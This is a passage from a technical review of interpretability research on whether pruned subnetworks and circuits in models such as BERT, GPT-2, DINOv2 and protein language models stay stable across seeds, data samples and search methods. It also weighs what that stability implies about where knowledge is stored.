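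A fixed minimum Jaccard index of 0.8 suits sparse circuits better than pruned BERTs. If two masks each keep half of BERT's heads, they must share 64 of 72 to reach 0.8, equivalent to a kappa of 0.78. If they each keep 90% of the heads, unrelated masks average 0.82 and would pass. The index also counts every edge equally, so circuits that share a stable core and differ in a few minor edges can score the same as circuits that disagree about the most important edges.

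### A better score doesn't make every prompt use one circuit

Part of the instability comes from the way EAP-IG approximates an edge's effect. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replace it with a score based on conductance. Both methods move from one input to the other in *K* steps and compute a gradient at each step. EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, whereas conductance weights it by how far the signal moves during that step:

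$$I_{\mathrm{IG}}=\frac{a^{K}-a^{0}}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial Y(x^k)}{\partial a},\qquad I_{\mathrm{cond}}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(a^{k+1}-a^{k}\right)\frac{\partial Y(x^k)}{\partial a}$$

An invented example with two steps shows the difference.

| Edge | Signal movement in each step | Gradient in each step | True effect | EAP-IG | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, then 0.1 | 2, then 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
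| B | 0.5, then 0.5 | 1.4, then 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Edge A has the larger effect, but EAP-IG ranks it below B because it weights all steps equally, including one in which A's signal hardly changed. Wu and colleagues prove that if the output is a sum of separate contributions, conductance always ranks edges correctly, while EAP-IG may rank them incorrectly. A transformer's output is more complicated than such a sum, so the proof supports using conductance but doesn't guarantee that it ranks edges correctly in a real model.

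They tested both scores on four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. Circuits found with the new score overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and they reproduced the models' behaviour about as well. Some of the disagreement in earlier studies therefore came from the score.

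In the same paper, Wu and colleagues found that circuits also vary with the sentence template, and a better score doesn't remove this variation. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in a second language model, Pythia-160M. Training models to have sparse connections didn't clearly solve the problem.

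These results are hard to reconcile with an overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing. One reason may be that the sharpest split appeared in verb agreement, the task left out of the earlier paper's paraphrasing test. Averaging may also hide differences between prompts. If the model uses one circuit for half of the prompts and another for the rest, every large sample will give much the same mixture of edges from both. The search would then keep finding nearly the same circuit, even though the model doesn't use that circuit for any single prompt.

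BERT's importance scores are also averages, taken over a GLUE development set that contains many kinds of sentence, so a mask may combine heads that matter for different kinds. Even if the masks agreed perfectly, the model might not handle every example in the same way.

### Similar steering vectors from different edges

Researchers can sometimes get nearly the same intervention from different circuits. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which are added to a model's internal vectors to make a behaviour less common. The method starts from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large set. An edge links two features in neighbouring layers if both are active on the same input, they point in similar directions, and the pair is more common on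 examples of the target behaviour than on contrasting ones. The method keeps the best 30 edges and averages the directions of their features within each layer.

Saadatinia and colleagues tested stability by drawing new example prompts twice for Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, without retraining it. They studied toxic text and sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user's stated opinion. The two circuits shared 26 of their 30 edges for toxicity (a Jaccard index of 0.77) and 22 of 30 for sycophancy (0.58). The steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy, where 1 means the same direction, and they reduced the behaviours by nearly the same amount.

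The two measures are not directly comparable, because vectors that share most of their features will be similar anyway. If all features were at right angles to one another, the shared features alone would give similarities of roughly 0.93 for toxicity and 0.77 for sycophancy. The actual similarity is no higher than this for toxicity but much higher for sycophancy, so the sycophancy features that changed must have pointed in similar directions to the ones that replaced them. This is good evidence of interchangeable parts, but only for sycophancy.

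The headline figures also come from a single pair of samples. In another experiment, Saadatinia and colleagues compared the circuits from two random redraws with the circuit from the original data. The circuits from the redraws appear to be the same two as in the first pair, because the behavioural results match.

| Comparison | Toxicity, edges | Toxicity, vectors | Sycophancy, edges | Sycophancy, vectors |
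|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two redraws with each other | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| The redraws with the original | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

The vectors are still more alike than the edges, but neither is as stable as the first row suggests. The choice of contrasting prompts can matter even more. Replacing only those prompts with another sample from the same source reduced the steering effect on sycophancy from 0.070 to 0.014, and replacing them with unrelated web text eliminated it.

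### Repeating a search that has random steps

*Certified Circuits* reached a mean overlap of 0.973 in an image-recognition network, the highest among these studies, but its seeds changed only the random deletions inside the search.

The method starts with 50 images of one class, such as crocodiles. In each of 1,000 runs, it deletes each image with a probability of 60% and finds a circuit from the rest. A neuron enters the final circuit if it appears in clearly more than 95% of the runs. If neither inclusion nor exclusion reaches that level, the method treats the neuron as undecided and leaves it out.

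This voting rule comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the threshold is τ and the deletion probability is *p*, the decisions it does make will remain the same after up to *r* changes to the dataset, where

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

With a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.6, *r* is 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one image. For circuits in GPT-2 small, it covers up to 59 changes. To reach 59, the method deletes 99% of a set of 100 prompts, which leaves an average of one prompt per run.

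This procedure almost guarantees high overlap between seeds. If a neuron's true inclusion rate is near 95%, its share of 1,000 votes has a standard error of only 0.7 percentage points. A new seed can therefore change the decision only for neurons very close to the threshold, and with more votes the overlap would approach 1. The seed test also doesn't compare the procedure with the ordinary method, so it doesn't show how much of the stability comes from voting.

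Leaving out the inconsistent neurons did not seem to make the circuits worse. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the certified circuits were 95% accurate with about a third of the neurons. The best ordinary circuits were 83% accurate with 70% of the neurons, and the full network was 78% accurate. However, each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit biased towards the answer "crocodile" would do well on crocodiles. The test also used the same images that the method had used to find the circuits.

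The super-survivors in BERT come from a similar vote across fine-tuning runs instead of subsets of data. Without retraining, they could barely do most of the tasks. So the parts that a search consistently finds in one model may be enough for that model, while the parts shared by several fine-tuned models may not be, but the tests are too different to establish this.

### Training the same vision model three times

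The closest recent parallel to the BERT experiment is *Pruning as a Lens* (Książek, Włodarczyk et al., 2026), a study of attention heads. It pruned two sizes of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and processes them much as BERT processes tokens. The smaller model, ViT-S, has 72 heads, and ViT-B has 144, the same number as BERT-base.

Their method learns which heads to keep while it trains the model. Each head has a score, and a smooth version of "keep the top 24" turns the scores into multipliers between 0 and 1. As training proceeds, these move closer to 0 or 1. The method then removes all but 24 heads and trains the remaining model for another ten passes. Every run therefore keeps the same number of heads, whereas in the BERT experiments pruning stopped at a separate performance limit for each run.

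Książek and colleagues fine-tuned each model to classify labelled ImageNet photographs and, separately, trained it by distillation to reproduce the internal vectors of the original, unpruned DINOv2. They ran three seeds for each combination of model and training method with the same settings, but don't specify what the seeds controlled. The head scores started at random values and every pass used a random subset of 64,000 images, so both probably differed between seeds. The attention weights stayed frozen at their pre-trained values.

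The table shows how many of the 24 heads survived in all three runs. For some combinations, the paper gives slightly different counts in two places. The last column gives the range of possible kappas, because the counts don't include how many heads survived in exactly two runs.

| Model and training | Heads in all three runs | Expected by chance | Possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, fine-tuning | 18 or 19 | 2.7 | 0.63 to 0.83 |
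| ViT-B, fine-tuning | 20 | 0.7 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| ViT-S, distillation | 14 | 2.7 | 0.38 to 0.69 |
| ViT-B, distillation | 2 or 4 | 0.7 | −0.10 to 0.50 |

Agreement after fine-tuning is far above the kappa of 0.15–0.32 for BERT's heads, even at the lower end of each range, so attention heads can be stable across training runs. Three runs are few, but 20 shared heads out of 24 would be very unlikely to arise from sampling error if the true kappa were 0.3.

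The distilled ViT-B has much lower agreement but is more accurate. With 24 heads, it averages 80.6% on ImageNet, compared with 74.8% for the fine-tuned model. Its accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.6 points across the three runs, so quite different sets of heads must work about equally well.

The choice of heads still mattered. When Książek and colleagues chose 24 heads at random and trained the model by distillation, accuracy averaged 72.7%. The three learned selections scored about 8 points higher, although very few heads appeared in all three. This is stronger evidence for several good subnetworks than the BERT results, because random subnetworks of BERT often did nearly as well as the chosen ones after retraining.

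### Models with separate pre-training

All the BERT runs and these vision runs start from shared pre-trained weights, so the same head can be identified in each run. Without a common starting point, researchers have to decide which heads correspond. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) matches them by their attention patterns.

They trained small language models similar to GPT-2 in 26 configurations, with 50 seeds for most of them and five for the 12-layer models. They gave two models the same prompts and recorded each head's attention weights as a matrix for each prompt. For every head in one model, they found the most similar head in the same layer of the other model, measured by the average cosine similarity between the two heads' matrices. A head's stability is this highest similarity, averaged over all the other models.

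In the deeper models, the middle layers were generally the least stable. In a model with eight layers, for example, stability was close to 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. When Bali and colleagues allowed heads to match heads in any layer, most still matched a head at a similar depth, although those in the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often.

A similarity of 0.70 is less impressive than it sounds, because attention matrices resemble one another even if the heads do different things. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and its weights add up to 1. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens and another attends only to the first token. For a prompt of *n* tokens, their cosine similarity is

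$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{n}\right)}$$

The baseline is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50. This decline could explain part of another result, that stability drops sharply as prompts get longer. Taking the best match among eight or more heads raises the scores further.

The difference between layers may also depend on how distinctive their heads are. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers resemble the others in their layer least. In the early and late layers, where heads are more alike, a head can closely match one in another model even if it has no particular counterpart there. Subtracting the similarity between randomly paired heads from the same layer would show how much of the dip in the middle layers remains.

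Unstable heads can still matter to a model's predictions. The researchers removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Within a layer, the correlation between a head's stability and its importance was small and noisy, but it became more negative in later layers, where the heads that varied most between models tended to matter slightly more.

The residual stream, which carries the running sum of all the blocks' outputs, was steadier than the heads. This fits the idea that models can produce similar overall representations with different heads. But Bali and colleagues compared residual streams using centred kernel alignment, which ignores rotations of the whole space, and heads using cosine similarity, so we can't tell from the scores how much steadier the residual stream is.

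### Which features go with stability?

Stability is most clearly linked to the size of the units, as long as the model stays the same. When researchers retrain the model, how they train it seems to matter a great deal. Keeping fewer parts has no consistent effect on stability.

Reducing the budget had inconsistent effects in the vision models. When Książek and colleagues cut it from 24 heads to six under distillation, the number of heads kept in all three runs fell from 14 to none in ViT-S. In ViT-B, two of the six heads were the same in every run, a larger share than with 24 heads. A tight budget should help if a few heads score far above the rest, because every run would keep them. If several heads have similar scores near the cutoff, small differences between runs will still determine which ones survive.

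In the vision study, the best settings for fine-tuning and distillation used different learning rates for the head scores, which control how fast the selection changes. The rate was about 0.006 for fine-tuning ViT-B, 0.045 for fine-tuning ViT-S and 0.092 for distilling either model. Agreement was highest at the lowest rate and lowest at the highest, but four combinations are too few to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the training target. Running both kinds of training at the same rate would help.

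Longer training alone doesn't explain the high agreement after fine-tuning. The vision models trained for roughly 7,500 to 10,000 steps, far more than BERT on a small task such as MRPC, so their random starting values had more time to lose influence. But BERT trains even longer on MNLI, and none of its published kappas for heads exceeds 0.32. The frozen attention weights and the learned selection may also contribute.

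The optimiser can also affect stability with little change in performance. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with Adam and with AdamW, a version that shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the models with eight or 12 layers, while both sets predicted text about equally well. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable, so weight decay may work by limiting the growth of these weights. The models were pre-trained from random weights, and the effect could be much smaller in fine-tuning, which changes the weights very little.

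The best evidence on unit size comes from *Induction Meets Biology*, which searched for circuits in two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C. It kept the models fixed and used the same five samples of protein sequences to search for heads and for neurons.

| Model and unit | Found in at least one circuit | Found in at least four of five | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-3, heads | 180 | 149 | 83% |
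| ESM-3, neurons | 9,461 | 3,394 | 36% |
| ESM-C, heads | 124 | 102 | 82% |
| ESM-C, neurons | 19,233 | 3,510 | 18% |

Heads recur much more consistently than neurons. A head combines the effects of many weights, so a small change in the data is less likely to move it across the cut-off. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the circuits contained about 14% of ESM-3's heads but only about 3% of its neurons, and the neurons were selected as a fixed percentage of each layer. Unit size also can't be the only factor, because magnitude pruning keeps nearly the same individual BERT weights in every run, even though weights are far smaller units than heads. Those weights recur because fine-tuning hardly changes their magnitudes.

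The counts for ESM-3 imply a kappa of roughly 0.85 to 0.95 for heads when researchers prune one model repeatedly on different data. This comparison is still missing for BERT. BERT's scores may be less reliable, because ESM-3 is a much larger model and the search ranked its components once instead of removing them in rounds. But if BERT's scores were equally reliable, sampling error would explain little of the disagreement between seeds. Most of it would have to come from differences between the fine-tuned models or from step-by-step pruning magnifying those differences.

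## What does instability do to the claim that a subnetwork is the meaningful part?

Prasanna and colleagues cited the low agreement between runs as evidence that BERT's success on GLUE probably does not come from linguistic knowledge held in particular heads and MLPs. Inferring linguistic knowledge from pruning masks requires extra assumptions. How much instability weakens a claim about a subnetwork also depends on the specific claim.

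### The argument from instability

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If BERT performed well because particular parts hold linguistic knowledge, those parts would survive pruning in every run on a task.
2. The same parts do not survive in every run.
3. Therefore, BERT's good performance does not come from linguistic knowledge in particular parts.

Rogers states the first premise in the essay for The Gradient, writing that if the knowledge were there, the good subnetworks "would have been stable across random seeds".

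The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second is mostly true, although about 43 of the 144 heads have the same outcome in all five runs on a task, so the argument can't rule out knowledge in those heads. The first premise is much less secure. Rogers's conclusion is narrower than the version above, because it concerns knowledge "uniquely encoded" in specific parts. We have some reason to expect a part to survive every time if it is the only place BERT holds a piece of knowledge, but not if BERT holds the same knowledge in several places.

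Prasanna and colleagues also conclude that the surviving parts depend more on the random initialisation than on how useful particular pre-trained weights are for the task. But some of the disagreement between runs may come from measurement error rather than the initialisation.

### When knowledgeable parts would not survive

If several heads can replace one another, each run may keep a different one. The runs would then all use the same knowledge, even though none of those heads survives in every run. Rogers accepts that most parts may be redundant, or that they may differ in ways "the importance scores are not sensitive enough" to detect.

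Knowledge can also be spread over a combination of parts, as Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge. This helps explain instability only if different combinations can do the same job. If a function needs two particular heads together, removing either one hurts performance, so both should score high and survive. But suppose 20 heads each contribute a little to the same signal, and any 12 of them make it strong enough. There are 125,970 ways to choose 12 heads from 20, and if the 12 survivors are selected at random in each run, two runs will share only about seven of them on average.

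The importance score can also miss knowledge stored in a single head. Suppose a head matters only for passive sentences, which make up 2% of the development set, and its derivative on those sentences is ten times as large as a typical head's. Its average score is then a fifth of the typical score, so pruning will probably remove it early in every run. The model can get all the passive sentences wrong and still keep 90% of its score. We can then learn nothing from the masks about where the knowledge is, whether or not they agree across runs.

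Finally, the runs may not all use the same knowledge. McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT had similar MNLI scores but handled word order very differently.

An invented example shows what low agreement can still tell us. Suppose we start out considering three hypotheses equally likely.

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of low agreement if true | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
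| The knowledge is in one place, and the score detects it | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| The knowledge is in several places | 33% | 60% | 48% |
| No particular parts hold the knowledge | 33% | 60% | 48% |

Low agreement nearly rules out the first hypothesis, that the knowledge is in one place, but doesn't help us choose between the other two. The probability that particular parts hold the knowledge, whether in one place or several, falls only from 67% to 52%.

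Prasanna and colleagues suggest that pre-training may help because of the optimisation surface, the way the loss changes as the weights change. Pre-training could put BERT in a broad region of low loss, where fine-tuning easily finds a good solution. They cite an experiment in which pre-training on music helped a different kind of network learn language. That is evidence that pre-training can help without teaching anything about language, but it doesn't show that this happens in BERT. Pre-training could also provide both a good starting point and linguistic knowledge, and unstable masks would be unsurprising with either.

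### Five claims about a subnetwork

"This subnetwork is the meaningful part" can mean at least five things. Differences between seeds bear directly on only one of them.

| Claim | What differences between seeds show | What alternatives within one model show | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient:** it can do the task alone in this model | Nothing, because other runs are other models | Nothing against it, since several subnetworks can be sufficient | A good score on new examples with everything else switched off |
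| **Necessary:** this model needs it | Nothing directly | A working alternative without these parts counts against it | The model fails without these parts but copes without random sets of equal size |
| **Unique:** nothing else in this model is sufficient | A reason to look for alternatives | One working alternative refutes it | A thorough search that finds no alternative |
| **Reproducible:** fine-tuning BERT on this task reliably produces it | Direct evidence against it, if measurement error is small | How much disagreement the search causes by itself | High agreement over many seeds, well above a suitable baseline |
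| **Stored there:** pre-trained BERT keeps the relevant knowledge in these parts | Evidence against it only if the knowledge has one location and the score can detect it | BERT may hold copies elsewhere | Without these parts, fine-tuning fails to learn the task in every run; without others, it succeeds |

BERT's good subnetworks are sufficient in a weak sense, because they keep about 90% of the score on the examples used to select them. No one has yet tested whether the models need their super-survivors. The kappas are strong evidence that the survival of most heads is not reproducible under this pruning procedure.

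Retraining is better evidence than instability of where BERT stores knowledge. The super-survivors can't be the only parts that hold what is needed for MNLI, QQP and SST-2, because other parts learned those tasks about as well when retrained. For STS-B, the super-survivors may hold something the other parts lack, even though the complete masks vary between seeds.

### One trained model or a training procedure?

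Sufficiency, necessity and uniqueness are properties of one trained model, while reproducibility is a property of a procedure and can only be tested with several models. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction for pre-training. Most research on BERT uses the single set of weights that Google released, so a finding may reflect BERT's design and training data or only an accident of that one training run.

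They therefore pre-trained BERT-base 25 times with different starting weights and data orders, and published all the models. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of these models, but it beat all 25 on QQP and did worse than all of them on SQuAD. Small differences in the training setup may partly explain these two exceptions.

The pruning experiments fall between the two kinds of claim. They repeat fine-tuning five times, but always start from the same pre-trained model, Google's released BERT. Even if all five masks agreed, the experiments wouldn't show whether another pre-trained BERT had a comparable subnetwork.

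Sellam and colleagues also introduce the multi-bootstrap, a way to calculate uncertainty when both the seeds and the test examples are limited samples. It works as follows:

1. Draw as many seeds as there are in the study, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Draw a new set of test examples in the same way.
3. Average the score over all the chosen seeds and examples.
4. Repeat this many times, for instance 1,000, and use the spread of the averages as an estimate of uncertainty.

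If *S\** and (*X\**, *Y\**) are the chosen seeds and labelled examples, and ℓ is the score on one example, each repetition gives

$$\hat\theta^*=\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s}\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{i=1}^{n_x}\ell\left(X_i^*,Y_i^*,S_j^*\right)$$

Here *n_s* is the number of seeds and *n_x* is the number of examples. If each pre-training seed has several fine-tuning runs, the method first averages over those runs. To compare two treatments of the same pre-trained models, it draws the same seeds for both, which removes the variation they share. For unrelated models, it draws the seeds separately.

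Sellam and colleagues tested the method on gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the correlation between a model's treatment of 60 occupations and their actual gender balance. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 pre-trained models, so a study of one model could have found almost no bias or a great deal. Further training on text with swapped pronouns lowered the average from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001).

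They then tested whether it was better to use the swapped text from the start of pre-training. The average correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the shorter treatment, but the p-value was 0.13 when both seeds and occupations were resampled. Resampling only one of them would have overstated the evidence, giving a p-value of 0.005 for seeds alone and 0.053 for occupations alone.

The same method could compare a good subnetwork with a random one from the same run, by resampling the runs and the development examples together. It would need more than five runs, because its mathematical justification assumes large samples. The kappa calculation should also leave out pairs that compare a run with itself. When we resample five runs with repeats, these make up one pair in five on average, and their perfect agreement would raise a kappa of 0.2 to about 0.36.

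### Many explanations of one model

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that more than one explanation can pass researchers' tests even when the seed stays the same. They borrow the term identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests. They call two explanations incompatible if both address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

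Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute this as "either input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough that they could run every possible circuit on its own, and 85 circuits made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' actual values, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

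Starting from the algorithm didn't help. The researchers took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that responded to interventions the way each algorithm's intermediate steps should. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and together they could be mapped onto the network in 159 ways.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five also raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons.

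This is another reason to expect unstable masks. Even if every fine-tuning run produced the same computation, tiny differences in score might lead a search to return a different one of many valid circuits each time. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* likewise treats high variance as the statistical symptom of non-identifiability.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may not be representative. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for small sets of edges that can choose the right name to complete a sentence with all other edges switched off. After finding one, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, were both 100% accurate but shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Random circuits of these sizes would share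 about 46.

Each circuit also appeared necessary. When the researchers removed either one from the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though most of the other circuit was still there. This is partly because the search favours circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. A circuit can therefore pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity without being unique.

Chen, Jin and colleagues seem to go too far in taking their results as evidence against even a small essential core. Eleven edges appeared in all 20 circuits found with the overlap penalty, whereas 20 random circuits of this size would almost never have even one edge in common. Unlike BERT's super-survivors, those 11 edges also worked well on their own, with over 90% accuracy. A common core can therefore be a tiny share of a circuit's edges and still account for most of its accuracy.

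Three of the 11 edges alone reached 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The model therefore needs at least two of these edges but no particular one, so a list of individually necessary parts would omit all three.

Uniqueness can also vary between questions. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the first step alone. In three small language models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the values of randomly chosen neurons never did.

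Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Depending on the case, the smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between less and more confident after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test. The experiment also measures which neurons are enough to change an answer, and these may differ from the neurons that are enough to produce the right one.

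### Replies in defence of subnetwork claims

**An explanation of one fine-tuned model may not hold for models fine-tuned with other seeds.** Someone who wants to know why a particular deployed model made a decision can reasonably study that model alone. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) accepts that generalisation doesn't matter for this purpose, but argues that most interpretability research has broader aims.

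The reply is right about sufficiency, necessity and uniqueness, since other seeds have little direct bearing on them. It doesn't work for claims about what BERT learns from MNLI or where BERT keeps its grammar. Even a claim about one model has to hold up on new examples and when researchers look for alternatives, and it no longer applies once someone retrains the model. Automated tools could repeat the analysis each time, but as Trott points out, researchers would still need a way to describe what the resulting circuits have in common.

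**The function may be stable even if its location varies.** Trott notes that two models can have "the same" mechanism in that its parts do the same job, occupy similar positions, develop at the same point in training or connect to other parts in the same way. Trott tested some of these on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds for each of four sizes of the language model Pythia. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps at every size, and among models of the same size, the growth curves for pairs of seeds had an average correlation of 0.99. Their positions varied more, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

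*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers stronger evidence because it tested what the circuits do. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and the researchers searched for separate circuits for groups of common and rare tokens. The circuits had different edges, but a circuit found for one group generally worked for the others too. In four of the five models, the edges shared by most groups retained at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models trained to follow two different rules, so the tests weren't simply insensitive.

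Accepting this reply means keeping a claim about function but giving up the claim that one particular subnetwork is the meaningful part. The reply also needs adjusting for BERT, because fine-tuning barely changes attention patterns. A head that attends to the previous word in one run almost certainly does so in the next. At most, the runs rely on different heads from a group that can do the same job, and the function hasn't moved to a new head.

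To test this, researchers could group the heads by function before pruning and check whether every run keeps at least one head from each group. The groups would have to be small. If BERT had 12 functions with 12 heads each, and pruning kept a random half of all heads, the chance of losing a given function would be less than 1 in 4,000, so nearly every random mask would pass. With 72 functions and two heads for each, random pruning would lose about a quarter of the functions, so keeping them all would be evidence of stability.

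Trott's experiment has a related weakness because it measured only where heads attend, not how they affect the model's predictions. It shows that a pattern of attention recurs, but not that the pattern has the same effect in each model.

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that several incompatible explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict or control the model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This view is a good defence of pruning as a way to make BERT smaller, and of circuits as a way to change a model's behaviour. Anyone who adopts this view should claim only that a subnetwork is useful for a stated purpose, not that it is where the model does the task.

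### Would stable parts be meaningful?

High agreement across seeds would remove one objection to calling a subnetwork meaningful, but it wouldn't show that the subnetwork contains knowledge relevant to the task. Masks from magnitude pruning, for example, are stable mainly because they follow the sizes of the pre-trained weights.

A search can also produce stable results by always breaking ties in the same way, which hides the alternatives. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, normally goes through the heads in each layer in numerical order, so it largely repeats its choices when rerun with the same model, data and settings. That order is arbitrary, and when Chen, Jin and colleagues shuffled it, the circuits had 353 edges on average but only 174 in common.

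Parts can also be stable because every task uses them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were consistent for a given task but not specific to it, since circuits for different tasks contained largely the same MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but inconsistent. Before linking a part that survives every CoLA run to grammar, researchers should check that it is less important for unrelated tasks.

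Yavuz's other experiment comes closest to showing a stable part with no relevant content. It used questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 neurons on new questions reduced the preference by 24%, and the same neuron had the strongest effect every time. By the usual standards, this group is stable and causally important.

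But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The neurons' values were nearly constant, so they couldn't have carried much information about any particular city. Zeroing the neurons removed a constant signal that the model depended on.

BERT's pruning procedure has the same weakness, because it also sets a part's output to zero. A head that adds nearly the same vector for every input could score high and survive every run without carrying any information about the sentence. Replacing each head's output with its average over many examples would preserve a constant signal and remove only what varies with the input. A super-survivor whose importance disappeared in this test would be a poor candidate for storing linguistic knowledge.

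*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing findings against explicit alternative explanations. The title refers to a study in which standard analyses of a dead fish's brain scan showed apparent responses to social emotions. The paper warns that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

A suitable control for BERT would start five fine-tuning runs from one shared set of random weights and prune each with the usual procedure. The same heads might survive just because they started with large outputs. If kappa were again between 0.15 and 0.32, the agreement between the original runs would not be evidence that pre-training had stored anything in those heads.
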